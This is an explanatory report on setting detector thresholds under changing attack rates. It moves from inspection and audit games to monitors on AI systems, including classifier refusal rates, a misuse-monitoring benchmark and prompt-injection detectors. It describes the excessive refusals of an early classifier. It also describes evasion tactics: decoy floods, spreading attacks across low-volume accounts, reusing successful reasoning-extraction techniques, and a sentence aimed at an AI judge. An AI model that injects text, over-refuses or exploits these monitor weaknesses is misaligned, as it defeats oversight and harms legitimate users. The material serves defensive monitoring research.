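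| Up to 1,000 attacks a day | 0.95% | 97.9% | 10,600 | 20,200 | 4.4 million |
| Any attack rate | 16.6% | 99.97% | 166,000 | 167,000 | 235,000 |

Preparing for ten times the normal number of attacks doubles the cost of a normal day and cuts the cost of a bad day by 43%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often bad days occur, which the attackers partly control. These costs also hold only if the operator can handle every alarm. The middle threshold raises about 9,500 false alarms a day, eight times the review capacity, so it makes sense only if most alarms trigger a minor automatic response, such as a request to log in again.

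The middle threshold is the one with the lowest cost at 1,000 attacks a day, the upper end of its range. Cárdenas and colleagues proved that the equal-cost threshold is the best defence if the range includes the base rate at the top of the arch. Otherwise, the whole range lies on one side of the arch, and the best defence is the threshold with the lowest cost at the end closer to the top, which is the worst case and usually the upper end. For the invented monitor, the top is at a base rate of 29%. Few operators would expect attacks to become that common, so every plausible range lies on the rising side.

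They tried the method on their buffer overflow detector, which had performed much worse in use than in its evaluation. They allowed for attackers who could hide a tenth of their attacks and for a few new false alarms. The resulting threshold was guaranteed to cost at most 0.052 per program run, on a scale where a false alarm cost 100 and a miss 850. In use, it cost 0.027, compared with 0.069 for the original threshold. The improvement came from allowing for evasion and new false alarms, because the highest base rate they assumed was the one they had already measured. The actual rate was below the range they assumed, but this did no harm because fewer attacks meant lower costs.

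### Inspection games

The worst-case rule assumes that attackers gain whatever the operator loses, but a thief usually gains nothing from a false alarm and may lose a lot by being caught. An inspection game gives each side its own gains and losses. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) discusses a textbook example in which a worker chooses whether to work or shirk and a firm chooses whether to inspect. Working takes effort, which the worker counts as a loss of g. Inspecting costs the firm h. The firm pays a wage w unless it catches the worker shirking.

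If the firm always inspected, the worker would always work and the inspections would be wasted, but if it never inspected, the worker would shirk and inspections would become worthwhile. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options.

The worker earns w − g by working. If the firm inspects with probability y, shirking earns w(1 − y) on average. The two are equal when

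y = g/w.

An inspection costs the firm h and saves the wage w if the worker is shirking. If the worker shirks with probability x, inspecting breaks even when xw = h, so

x = h/w.

Suppose the wage is $100, avoiding effort is worth $20 to the worker and an inspection costs the firm $10. The firm inspects 20% of the time and the worker shirks 10% of the time. If an inspection costs only $5, shirking falls to 5%, but the firm still inspects 20% of the time. At the old shirking rate, each inspection would save an average of $10 in wages and cost only $5, so the firm would inspect constantly and the worker would have to shirk less. Cheaper inspection therefore lowers violations because inspecting becomes worthwhile at a lower violation rate.

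According to *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), each player's equilibrium rate depends entirely on the other player's payoffs. If a court also fined every worker caught shirking $100, the firm would therefore inspect only 10% of the time, but the worker would still shirk 10% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the paradox of penalties and cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. Stricter penalties may thus work better in practice than in the model, which assumes perfectly rational players who randomise deliberately.

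In an inspection game, the operator's costs partly determine the base rate. As calculated earlier, the invented monitor is worth running only if there are more than about 2.2 attacks a day. If attackers came whenever the operator ignored alarms and stayed away whenever reviewers investigated every alarm, the number of attacks would settle around that level. Halving the cost of a false alarm would lower that level to about 1.1 attacks a day.

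The invented monitor's reviewers investigate every alarm on a normal day, yet attackers still send 100 attacks. With a 90% detection rate, an attack is worth trying only if the attacker would gain more than nine times as much from success as they would lose by being caught. That is plausible for someone using a stolen account from another country, but less so for an employee who could lose their job. Inspection games are therefore more useful for modeling insiders than anonymous attackers.

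The firm does better if it can commit to an inspection rate and announce it first. Inspecting slightly more than 20% of the time makes shirking unprofitable, so the worker always works. If the work is worth $200 to the firm, its average profit rises from $80 to about $98. But the inspections then never find anything, so the firm is tempted to stop them. Operators of a monitor face the same temptation when attacks become rare. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites research showing that a separately rewarded supervisor can restore the commitment, although the supervisor might collude with the people being inspected.

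### Whether decision theory gets the threshold wrong

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that decision theory is fundamentally flawed for tuning these systems because it assumes that the configuration doesn't influence hackers. They found that firms would usually pay less with game theory, because decision theory often makes detectors too sensitive or not sensitive enough. They made the same case for fraud detection in *Configuration of Detection Software* (2004).

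In the 2004 model, a firm chooses its detector's setting and how often to investigate, and then a user decides whether to commit fraud. The user keeps the gain from fraud but pays a penalty if the firm detects it. If the firm investigates every alarm and nothing else, fraud stops paying once

detection rate = gain from fraud / penalty.

The base rate doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose fraud on the invented monitor's service gains a user $500 and the penalty is $1,000. A detection rate of 50% is enough to deter fraud, and with the same bell curves as before, the monitor would raise only about six false alarms a day. A decision analyst who expected 100 attacks a day would choose a detection rate of 93%, which would produce about 2,000 false alarms a day. If the penalty were only $505, deterrence would require a detection rate of 99%, which would produce about 20,000 false alarms a day,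 and the analyst's 93% would be too low to deter anyone.

Van Binsbergen and Marx reply that this comparison uses a naive kind of decision analysis, which puts a fixed probability of fraud into the decision tree. A careful analyst would instead work out the user's best response to each setting the firm could choose, and use that. Van Binsbergen and Marx prove that this analysis gives the same answer as game theory when one side moves first and the other has a single best response.

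They accept that game theory adds something when both sides choose at the same time. In the inspection game, an analyst who expects the worker to shirk more than h/w of the time will recommend constant inspection. But constant inspection would stop the shirking, so the analyst's starting assumption was wrong. The analyst can keep revising each side's decision in response to the other's, but may not reach consistent answers in any finite number of steps.

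They also correct the solution of the 2004 model. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan looked for the firm's best setting among those at which the user strictly prefers honesty. None of these is best, because the firm can always save a little more by lowering the detection rate closer to the point where the user is indifferent. The equilibrium is exactly at that point, with the user staying honest. An operator could get almost the same result by setting the detection rate just above it.

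Neither side defends treating the attack rate as fixed, so they disagree less than the exchange suggests. Van Binsbergen and Marx seem right that an analyst can predict an opponent's response without adopting a new theory. But Cavusoglu and Raghunathan were criticising what many firms do, and a firm that uses last year's fraud rate in its calculation still makes the mistake they describe.

A firm may also correct the mistake by learning. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, found that the gap between the two approaches narrows over time if a firm estimates future hacking effort from past observations. How much the firm loses in the meantime depends on how it learns. Learning requires the firm to observe hacking effort, but successful evasion can look like a fall in attacks, as it did with the estimates based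 on alarm counts.

The main practical difficulty with game theory is estimating attackers' payoffs. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge this and say that a probability of attack is easier to obtain. They also found that decision theory can do as well as game theory or better when the two methods recommend similar settings. Collins, who judged detectors by how much attackers could gain, described the resulting numbers as qualitative. One set of payoffs is also unlikely to fit attackers as different as a teenager, a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service.

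Errors in the payoffs can be especially harmful because the deterrence threshold is at the point where fraud stops being profitable. If the operator sets a detection rate of 50% and the true ratio of gain to penalty is 60%, fraud is still profitable and half of it succeeds. The expected-cost rule is less sensitive to error. In the earlier table, an operator who expected 1,000 attacks a day and got 100 would incur about twice the lowest possible cost. A cautious operator could use estimated payoffs to decide which attack rates are plausible and then choose a threshold for the worst of them.

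Some models also let attackers choose what their attacks look like. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) study an attacker who weighs the gain from an attack against the loss from being detected, and a defender who weighs detecting attacks against raising false alarms. They give an efficient way to compute every equilibrium. Letting attackers choose how their attacks look makes the model more realistic, but the defender then needs to know how much attackers lose by disguising them.

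### Choosing which alerts to investigate

When a team can investigate only some of its alerts, attackers can exploit the order in which it investigates them. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, model this as a game that repeats over many periods. Ordinary activity produces false alerts of several types. The attacker sees the queue of alerts, knows the defender's policy and chooses attacks within a limited budget. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting and chooses which to investigate. An attack fails if the defender investigates any alert it caused.

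There are far too many possible policies to compare one by one, so the method starts with a few per side and finds the best mixture for each side. It then uses machine learning to train a new policy for each side that does as well as possible against the other's mixture. It adds both policies to the collection and repeats until neither side can improve much, which took fewer than 15 rounds in the experiments.

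One test used recorded attacks and Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection system. The researchers scaled up the false alerts from a small network to about 92,000 per half-hour, and in one comparison the defender could investigate 1,000. The learned policy did 50% better than dividing investigations equally among the alert types. Following Suricata's priorities did worse than either. The two top-priority types produced about 48,000 false alerts per half-hour, so a defender who always started with them would never reach the lower-priority type that one of the web attacks triggered.

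In a second test, on card payments, the learned policy usually did at least 25% better than the alternatives. An older method did 8% to 13% better against a simple attacker who always chose the most damaging frauds, but a more careful attacker could exploit it.

The learned policy still outperformed the alternatives when attackers' budgets were 50% larger or smaller than the defender expected. This error worsened its results by only about 5% in the intrusion test and by less than 10% in the fraud test. That is encouraging for an operator who doesn't know the exact attack rate, but a hundredfold flood is far outside the range tested. The most important assumption is that the defender knows how many false alerts of each type to expect. Attackers can change those numbers by sending decoys, but the model doesn't include that option.

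### Random audits

Audits can deter insiders even if auditors check only a small share of the insiders' actions. In *Audit Games* (2013), a hospital randomly audits employees' access to medical records and chooses how severely to punish violations. Severe punishment also hurts the hospital, so it can't just combine rare audits with enormous fines. The hospital commits to its audit policy first, and the employee responds. The paper argues that the policy should work even if everyone knows it. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to defenders whose inspection resources can cover only some of the targets.

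*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied a related model to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where staff opened records about 1.8 million times a day and triggered more than 30,000 alerts. The auditor randomises the order in which to check alert types and limits the time spent on each. Employees know this policy when they decide whether to snoop and on whose record. Finding the best policy is computationally hard, so the researchers used approximations, which came within about 1% of the best solution in a small test case.

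They then tested the model on 28 days of hospital records, using seven types of alert that together produced about 420 alerts a day on average. One type flagged employees who opened the records of people who shared their surname. With enough time to check 90 alerts a day, the auditor could deter every potential violator in the model. Checking the most serious types first did much worse, because employees could predict which violations the auditor was unlikely to reach.

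The researchers invented the gains and penalties, so 90 audits a day is not a staffing recommendation. The result depends even more on the assumptions that violations make up a negligible share of alerts and that employees can't change the number of ordinary alerts. Yan and colleagues argue that employees would lose more by manipulating the alerts than they would gain from a few undetected violations. This is reasonable for hospital staff, who use their own names and have other work to do. An outsider with software that sends decoys could easily break these assumptions.

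*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) addresses another weakness of audit models. When many people respond to the same audit policy, several stable outcomes may be possible, and the auditor can't choose which one occurs. The paper therefore presents policies that guarantee a result even in the worst of these outcomes. The auditor sets a probability of checking each report, which works somewhat like a toll that steers drivers away from a busy route.

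### Waiting for more evidence

An operator can also wait for further alarms about the same user before acting. One alarm from the invented monitor means an 8.3% chance of an attack. A second alarm from rechecking the same session would raise the chance to 98.8% if the two results were independent. However, only 81% of attacks would raise both alarms, and an attacker could do damage before the second one.

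*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long an operator should wait before acting on a signal. The optimal waiting time is often difficult to apply, so the paper also proposes a simpler, short-sighted policy. In simulations, this simpler policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than common alternatives, including policies that act after a fixed number of signals.

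Waiting for more signals is useful mostly when they add new evidence about the same person. If a harmless habit sets off the monitor once, it may well do so every day, and ten such alarms are little more informative than one. Attackers can also avoid a second alarm by using each stolen account only once. An operator can combine alarms from accounts that share a device or a payment card, but will sometimes treat a family or an office as a single suspicious user.

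## Monitors on AI systems and their false-positive budgets

AI developers can also combine alarms from the same account, since one customer may send hundreds of requests a day. But most of their monitors first judge a single request, reply or task, and developers often decide how strict to make them by setting a limit on false alarms.

### What the monitors read and what an alarm does

Some monitors read a user's prompt before the model answers. Others read the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. A third kind reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it produces each word. If the model acts as an agent that runs programs or sends emails, a monitor can also read those actions and their results.

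An alarm may block the request, cut off the reply, or pass the case to a slower monitor or a person. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also downgrades some requests. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company promised to tell people when this happens. These notices help honest users complain about mistakes, but also show attackers which attempts failed. After repeated or serious alarms, a developer may warn the user, suspend the account or close it.

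The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Passing a harmless request to a second monitor takes a little computing time, whereas closing an account by mistake can cut a business off from a tool it relies on. Developers can therefore allow many more false positives in a first check than in one that leads to a refusal.

### Refusal rates of deployed classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes monitors that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained classifiers on them. Their prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

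The next version used a false-positive budget. Its thresholds were set to catch the most attacks while raising the false-positive rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from a public collection, with looser limits of 5% on two other tests. On 5,000 real conversations, these classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals. That version covered only chemical weapons. Classifiers built the same way for all four kinds of weapon had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

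*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor to Constitutional Classifiers. A low-compute probe of the model's activations screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The researchers ran it on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it would have refused 0.05% of queries.

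The table applies each published rate to the invented monitor's million benign sessions.

| System | What the researchers counted | Rate | Equivalent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Traffic refused | 44% | 440,000 |
| Improved 2025 version, all four kinds of weapon | False positives on real traffic | 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Improved 2025 version, chemical weapons only | Extra refusals per conversation | 0.38% | 3,800 |
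| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison in 2026 | Queries refused | 0.073% | 730 |
| 2026 system | Queries refused | 0.05% | 500 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system. Both descriptions need qualifying. The paper counts every refused query, so the figure includes any real attacks that the system caught. While attacks are rare, it is an upper bound on the false-positive rate, but a surge in attacks would raise it even if the system refused honest users only as often as before.

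The 87% drop is relative to the 0.38% from 2025. Relative to the rebuilt version of the older design, the drop is only about a third. The 2025 figure is also per conversation, while the 2026 figure is per query. If refusals were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect 0.5% of ten-query conversations, which is higher than 0.38%. Refusals probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true figure should be lower.

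### A benchmark with a budget of 10%

Academic researchers have to work with looser budgets. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. In others, the agent reads a harmful instruction hidden in something like an email. The rest show harmless tasks or an agent refusing to do harm. A language model wrote the agents' messages and simulated their tools, so the transcripts are not records of real misuse.

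Pramod and colleagues compared the monitors' detection rates with the false-positive rate kept below 10%. They rejected F1, a common measure that combines precision, P, with the detection rate, D:

F1 = 2PD / (P + D).

F1 depends on the base rate because precision does, and attacks make up a far larger share of a benchmark than of real traffic. With the same threshold and error rates, the invented monitor would have an F1 of 0.95 on equal numbers of attacks and benign sessions, but it has an F1 of 0.15 on its normal traffic. Pramod and colleagues also argue that a false-positive budget is closer to how operators choose a threshold, since they can review only a limited number of alarms.

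On the invented monitor's traffic, however, a 10% budget would allow 100,000 false alarms a day, about 83 times what its reviewers can handle. Even if the monitor caught 96 of the 100 daily attacks, about one alarm in 1,040 would be real. Reviewers who picked alarms at random would review about one real attack a day, compared with 90 at the monitor's usual threshold.

The benchmark is too small to test a much lower false-positive budget. It has about 525 harmless transcripts for evaluating monitors on split-up requests, so a single false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 0.19%. A monitor with no false alarms could still have a true false-positive rate of almost 0.6%. The monitor that performs best at a 10% budget might therefore do worse than others at 0.1%, where the result depends on the few harmless transcripts that look most like attacks.

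Pramod and colleagues set their false-positive budget on benign traffic only. They note that this is nearly the same as limiting all alarms when misuse is rare, because almost every alarm is then false. Attackers can make the two limits differ by flooding the monitor with attacks, because most alarms are then real. Research on models that might themselves be the adversary also assumes a fixed audit budget and a model that may misbehave only rarely.

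To block harm, an alarm also has to come at the right time. Pramod and colleagues credited a monitor only if its first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. On split-up requests, several monitors caught about 95% of harmful transcripts within the 10% false-positive budget, but in the main comparison the best monitor raised its first alarm in that window only half the time. Most mistimed alarms came too early, often over preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

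### When too many harmless sessions get the top score

Some of the monitors could not meet even the 10% budget. Each rated suspicion on a scale from 1 to 10. If a monitor gives the top score to a share φ of benign sessions, any threshold that raises alarms at all must include them, so

false-positive rate ≥ φ.

Pramod and colleagues call this the saturation floor. On hidden instructions, a monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation had a floor of 63%, and one that looked for a harmful goal in the user's messages and the tools' output had a floor of 86%. Even a 1% floor would give the hypothetical monitor at least 10,000 false alarms a day.

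An operator could stay within the budget by raising alarms on a random sample of the sessions with the top score. With a floor of 63% and a budget of 10%, the sample would be about one in six of those sessions, so the monitor would catch at most about one attack in six. Averaging several ratings per session, as Pramod and colleagues did for most models, separates some of the tied sessions but not those that get a 10 every time.

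The floors are high because the benign transcripts in this part of the benchmark also contain a malicious instruction, but the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task. A monitor that reacts to the instruction will therefore flag benign and attack transcripts alike. The same language model did far better when asked to judge the agent's latest action, catching 99.7% of these attacks within the budget.

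Few real sessions contain malicious instructions, so a monitor that judges content would normally have a much lower minimum number of alarms. But attackers could raise the number of alarms by sending instructions that agents refuse to follow, using these failed attacks as decoys.

Monitors that judged actions had a milder form of this problem. Most flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at its first opportunity to do harm. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because nothing harmful happened. That classification is right for a monitor that blocks actions, but a developer deciding whether to close an account might reasonably want to know that the account's owner keeps asking for help with a crime.

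### How prompt-injection detectors miss new kinds of attack

A detector's measured performance can change because attacks become more or less common, or because the kinds of attack change. Biswas tried to separate these causes. Precision, F1 and average calibration error change with the base rate, but the false-positive and miss rates do not. Biswas added a third measure that does not change with the base rate, called severity, which is the detector's confidence that the attacks it missed were harmless.

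Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every reported case, however many attacks the detector missed. Biswas concludes that when the detectors miss an attack, they classify it as benign with near certainty. That conclusion follows partly from the study's 1% false-positive budget, which set the thresholds for the three main detectors at attack probabilities between 0.4% and 2.8%. A missed attack has to score below the threshold, so severity for these detectors could not have been lower than 0.97.

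Other results in the study support the warning better. One detector caught 78% of the scams and misinformation hidden in documents, yet gave these attacks an average probability of only about 9%. If an operator sent a reviewer only uncertain cases, such as those scored between 20% and 80%, the reviewer would never see many of the attacks. Biswas also ran the hidden instructions against two small language models with no other defence. Those that the two larger detectors missed succeeded roughly four times in ten, about as often as those they caught.

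False-positive rates also exceeded the budget on new kinds of harmless text. The worst detector flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, but 40% of harmless documents and 46% of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. At the 40% rate, the invented monitor would raise 400,000 false alarms a day if all its sessions involved such documents.

Cunningham and colleagues had a much better result when they set the thresholds of three earlier designs to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Those designs then refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of real traffic. The public conversations were presumably closer to what Claude's users write than Biswas's short prompts were to long documents. An operator who adds a new use, such as reading email, should therefore recheck the threshold on harmless examples of that use.

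### Automated attackers and their accounts

The most detailed public figures on attack volume concern distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation is common, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude without permission and treats covert campaigns as attacks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Hacker News (2026) reported that MiniMax conducted more than 13 million of them.

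Later campaigns were larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. It also gives enough detail to compare three campaigns by account.

| Campaign, as attributed by Anthropic | Exchanges | Period | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | 1 day | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
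| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | 20 days | more than 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, one episode | almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |

A limit on requests per account could catch the first campaign, but an account with six or 13 exchanges a day looks like an ordinary customer's.

The same is true if the operator counts alarms. Suppose a monitor recognises 5% of an attacker's exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of an honest user's. An account with 860 malicious exchanges a day would raise about 43 alarms, while an honest user with 100 exchanges a day would raise one every ten days. Five alarms in a day would reliably justify an investigation, as long as the false alarms were independent. But an account with six malicious exchanges a day would raise an alarm about every three days and would almost never reach five in a day. To detect the attack, the operator would have to recognise that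 thousands of such accounts belong together.

Anthropic tries to use metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to the same reselling network, then trace the network's traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. Its investigators can also see things that no single exchange reveals. In one case, a company ran dating apps whose supposedly human members were mostly Claude, which wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary role play, so a monitor that checked them separately would have been unlikely to flag them.

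Linking accounts is harder when many people share one. AI News describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic found another account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. The precision of an alarm on such an account depends on what the other customers are doing, and closing the account affects all of its customers.

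Bans do not necessarily end a campaign. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Another laboratory made more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. The laboratory needed only a few successes because it could repeat them, so the low success rate in the test was little indication of the damage to come.

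Strong safeguards can also send attackers elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because its staff thought those two had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards had lowered the base rate of attacks on it. If Anthropic loosened those safeguards because attacks had become rare, Zhipu might come back.

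### What developers do not publish

Developers' threat reports describe selected cases. Anthropic (2025) presented several recent examples of misuse, and in September 2026 the company said its latest cases were not typical. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also consists of case studies. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted since February 2024, but a network can be a few people or thousands of accounts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned over a year for hacking-related misuse, but it did not give the number of attempts.

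Account bans come closest to a regular count. Anthropic published figures for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), then added the second half in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and the first half of 2026 in July (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
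| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, but misuse may not have risen as much. The figures include people who used Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and the company may have found more fraudulent accounts or enforced its rules more strictly.

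The overturned bans don't give a false-positive rate either. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, more than 99.6% of the bans in early 2026 would have been correct. But some honest users never appeal, and it is unclear how many unsuccessful appeals should have succeeded. Calculating the rate would also require the number of honest accounts, which these figures don't include.

Outsiders know even less about missed attacks. If all 11.4 million bans were correct, they could be 90% of about 12.7 million abusive accounts or 9% of about 127 million. Only one case in Anthropic's September report, a distillation campaign, involved its most capable models. That could mean the safeguards on those models deterred attackers, or that attackers using them were better at avoiding detection.

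Developers sometimes learn of misuse from outside. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud operation after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). If developers published how many of their cases began with such tips, outsiders could roughly estimate how much misuse the developers' own monitors miss. The estimate would depend on the tips being a fair sample of misuse, but they probably favour schemes whose victims complain.

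### AI reviewers and the computing bill

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, or about 63,000 a day. Spending 20 minutes on each would have taken about 3,500 analysts, so software presumably made most of the decisions. Software can also read far more than people can. Given the invented monitor's traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' first stage would send about 55,000 sessions a day to the second stage, 46 times as many as the human reviewers can investigate.

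A flood would then mainly increase the operator's costs. If 11,000 decoys all reached the second stage, its workload would grow by a fifth, and no queue would form as long as the operator had spare computers. Doubling the workload would take 55,000 decoys. According to Anthropic, the whole system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run the model, so doubling the second stage's workload would add about another 1%. Answering the 55,000 extra requests would take more computing than that, because they would increase the model's traffic by about 5.5%.

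More thorough AI monitors cost much more to run. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a monitor rereads the whole conversation at every message, its total reading grows with the square of the conversation's length. For 72 messages of equal length, it would read 2,628 messages in total, about 36 times as many as a monitor that read each message once. Longer written reasoning can multiply a monitor's output by ten to a hundred. An operator can cut the cost by checking only the agent's own messages, or by saving thorough reviews for sessions that a cheaper monitor has flagged.

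Even then, people still have to review appeals. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. If each took 20 minutes to review, that would occupy about 122 analysts. Attackers with thousands of banned accounts could also flood the appeals process, making honest users wait longer for a correction. An operator could let software decide appeals too, but the software might repeat the original mistake.

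An AI reviewer improves precision less if it makes the same mistakes as the monitor. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of the invented monitor's true alarms and 5% of its false ones. On a normal day, that would leave about 86 real attacks and 50 false alarms, a precision of 63%. If the harmless sessions that misled the monitor also misled the reviewer half of the time, 500 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 15%. A test on randomly chosen harmless sessions would not reveal the difference, because few of them mislead the monitor.

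There is some evidence that monitors share errors. Biswas asked a general language model to judge whether texts contained a prompt injection. It missed 80% of the hidden instructions that changed an agent's task without containing anything harmful. The three specialised detectors also missed this kind most often. The model's misses were partly due to its threshold, which flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents when the budget allowed 1%. The model ranked most of these attacks above harmless documents, so a threshold set on documents would have caught more of them.

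One part of a monitor can also bias another. Pramod and colleagues built a monitor in which one part summarized the untrusted text and a second part used the summary to give the verdict. The monitor gave the top suspicion score to about a quarter of the harmless transcripts in one set, and a follow-up check suggested that the summaries had biased the second part toward finding harm.

Monitors that work differently can catch more attacks together than similar ones. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their activation probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. In another of Biswas's tests, a sentence addressed to the judge raised its miss rate from 71% to 81% but made two specialised detectors catch far more of the attacks. An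 operator who used both a judge and a specialised detector would be harder to fool than one who ran the same model twice.

It is less clear whether AI reviewers, like people, become stricter or more lenient when attacks are rare. Biswas's judge scored each text separately, and the study didn't vary the share of attacks the judge had recently seen. A model that reviews each session with the same instructions and no memory of earlier sessions can't learn from a quiet month that attacks are rare. But prevalence could still influence it if the operator gave it many sessions at once, told it that most alarms were false, or retrained it on recent decisions.

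Operators can test whether earlier sessions affect a reviewer's scores, and this is easier with software than with people. They could show an AI reviewer the same planted attack after a long run of harmless sessions and again after a mix of harmless sessions and attacks, then compare the scores. The reviewer can start each trial with no memory of the last, and thousands of trials would use computing time but none of the human analysts' review time.
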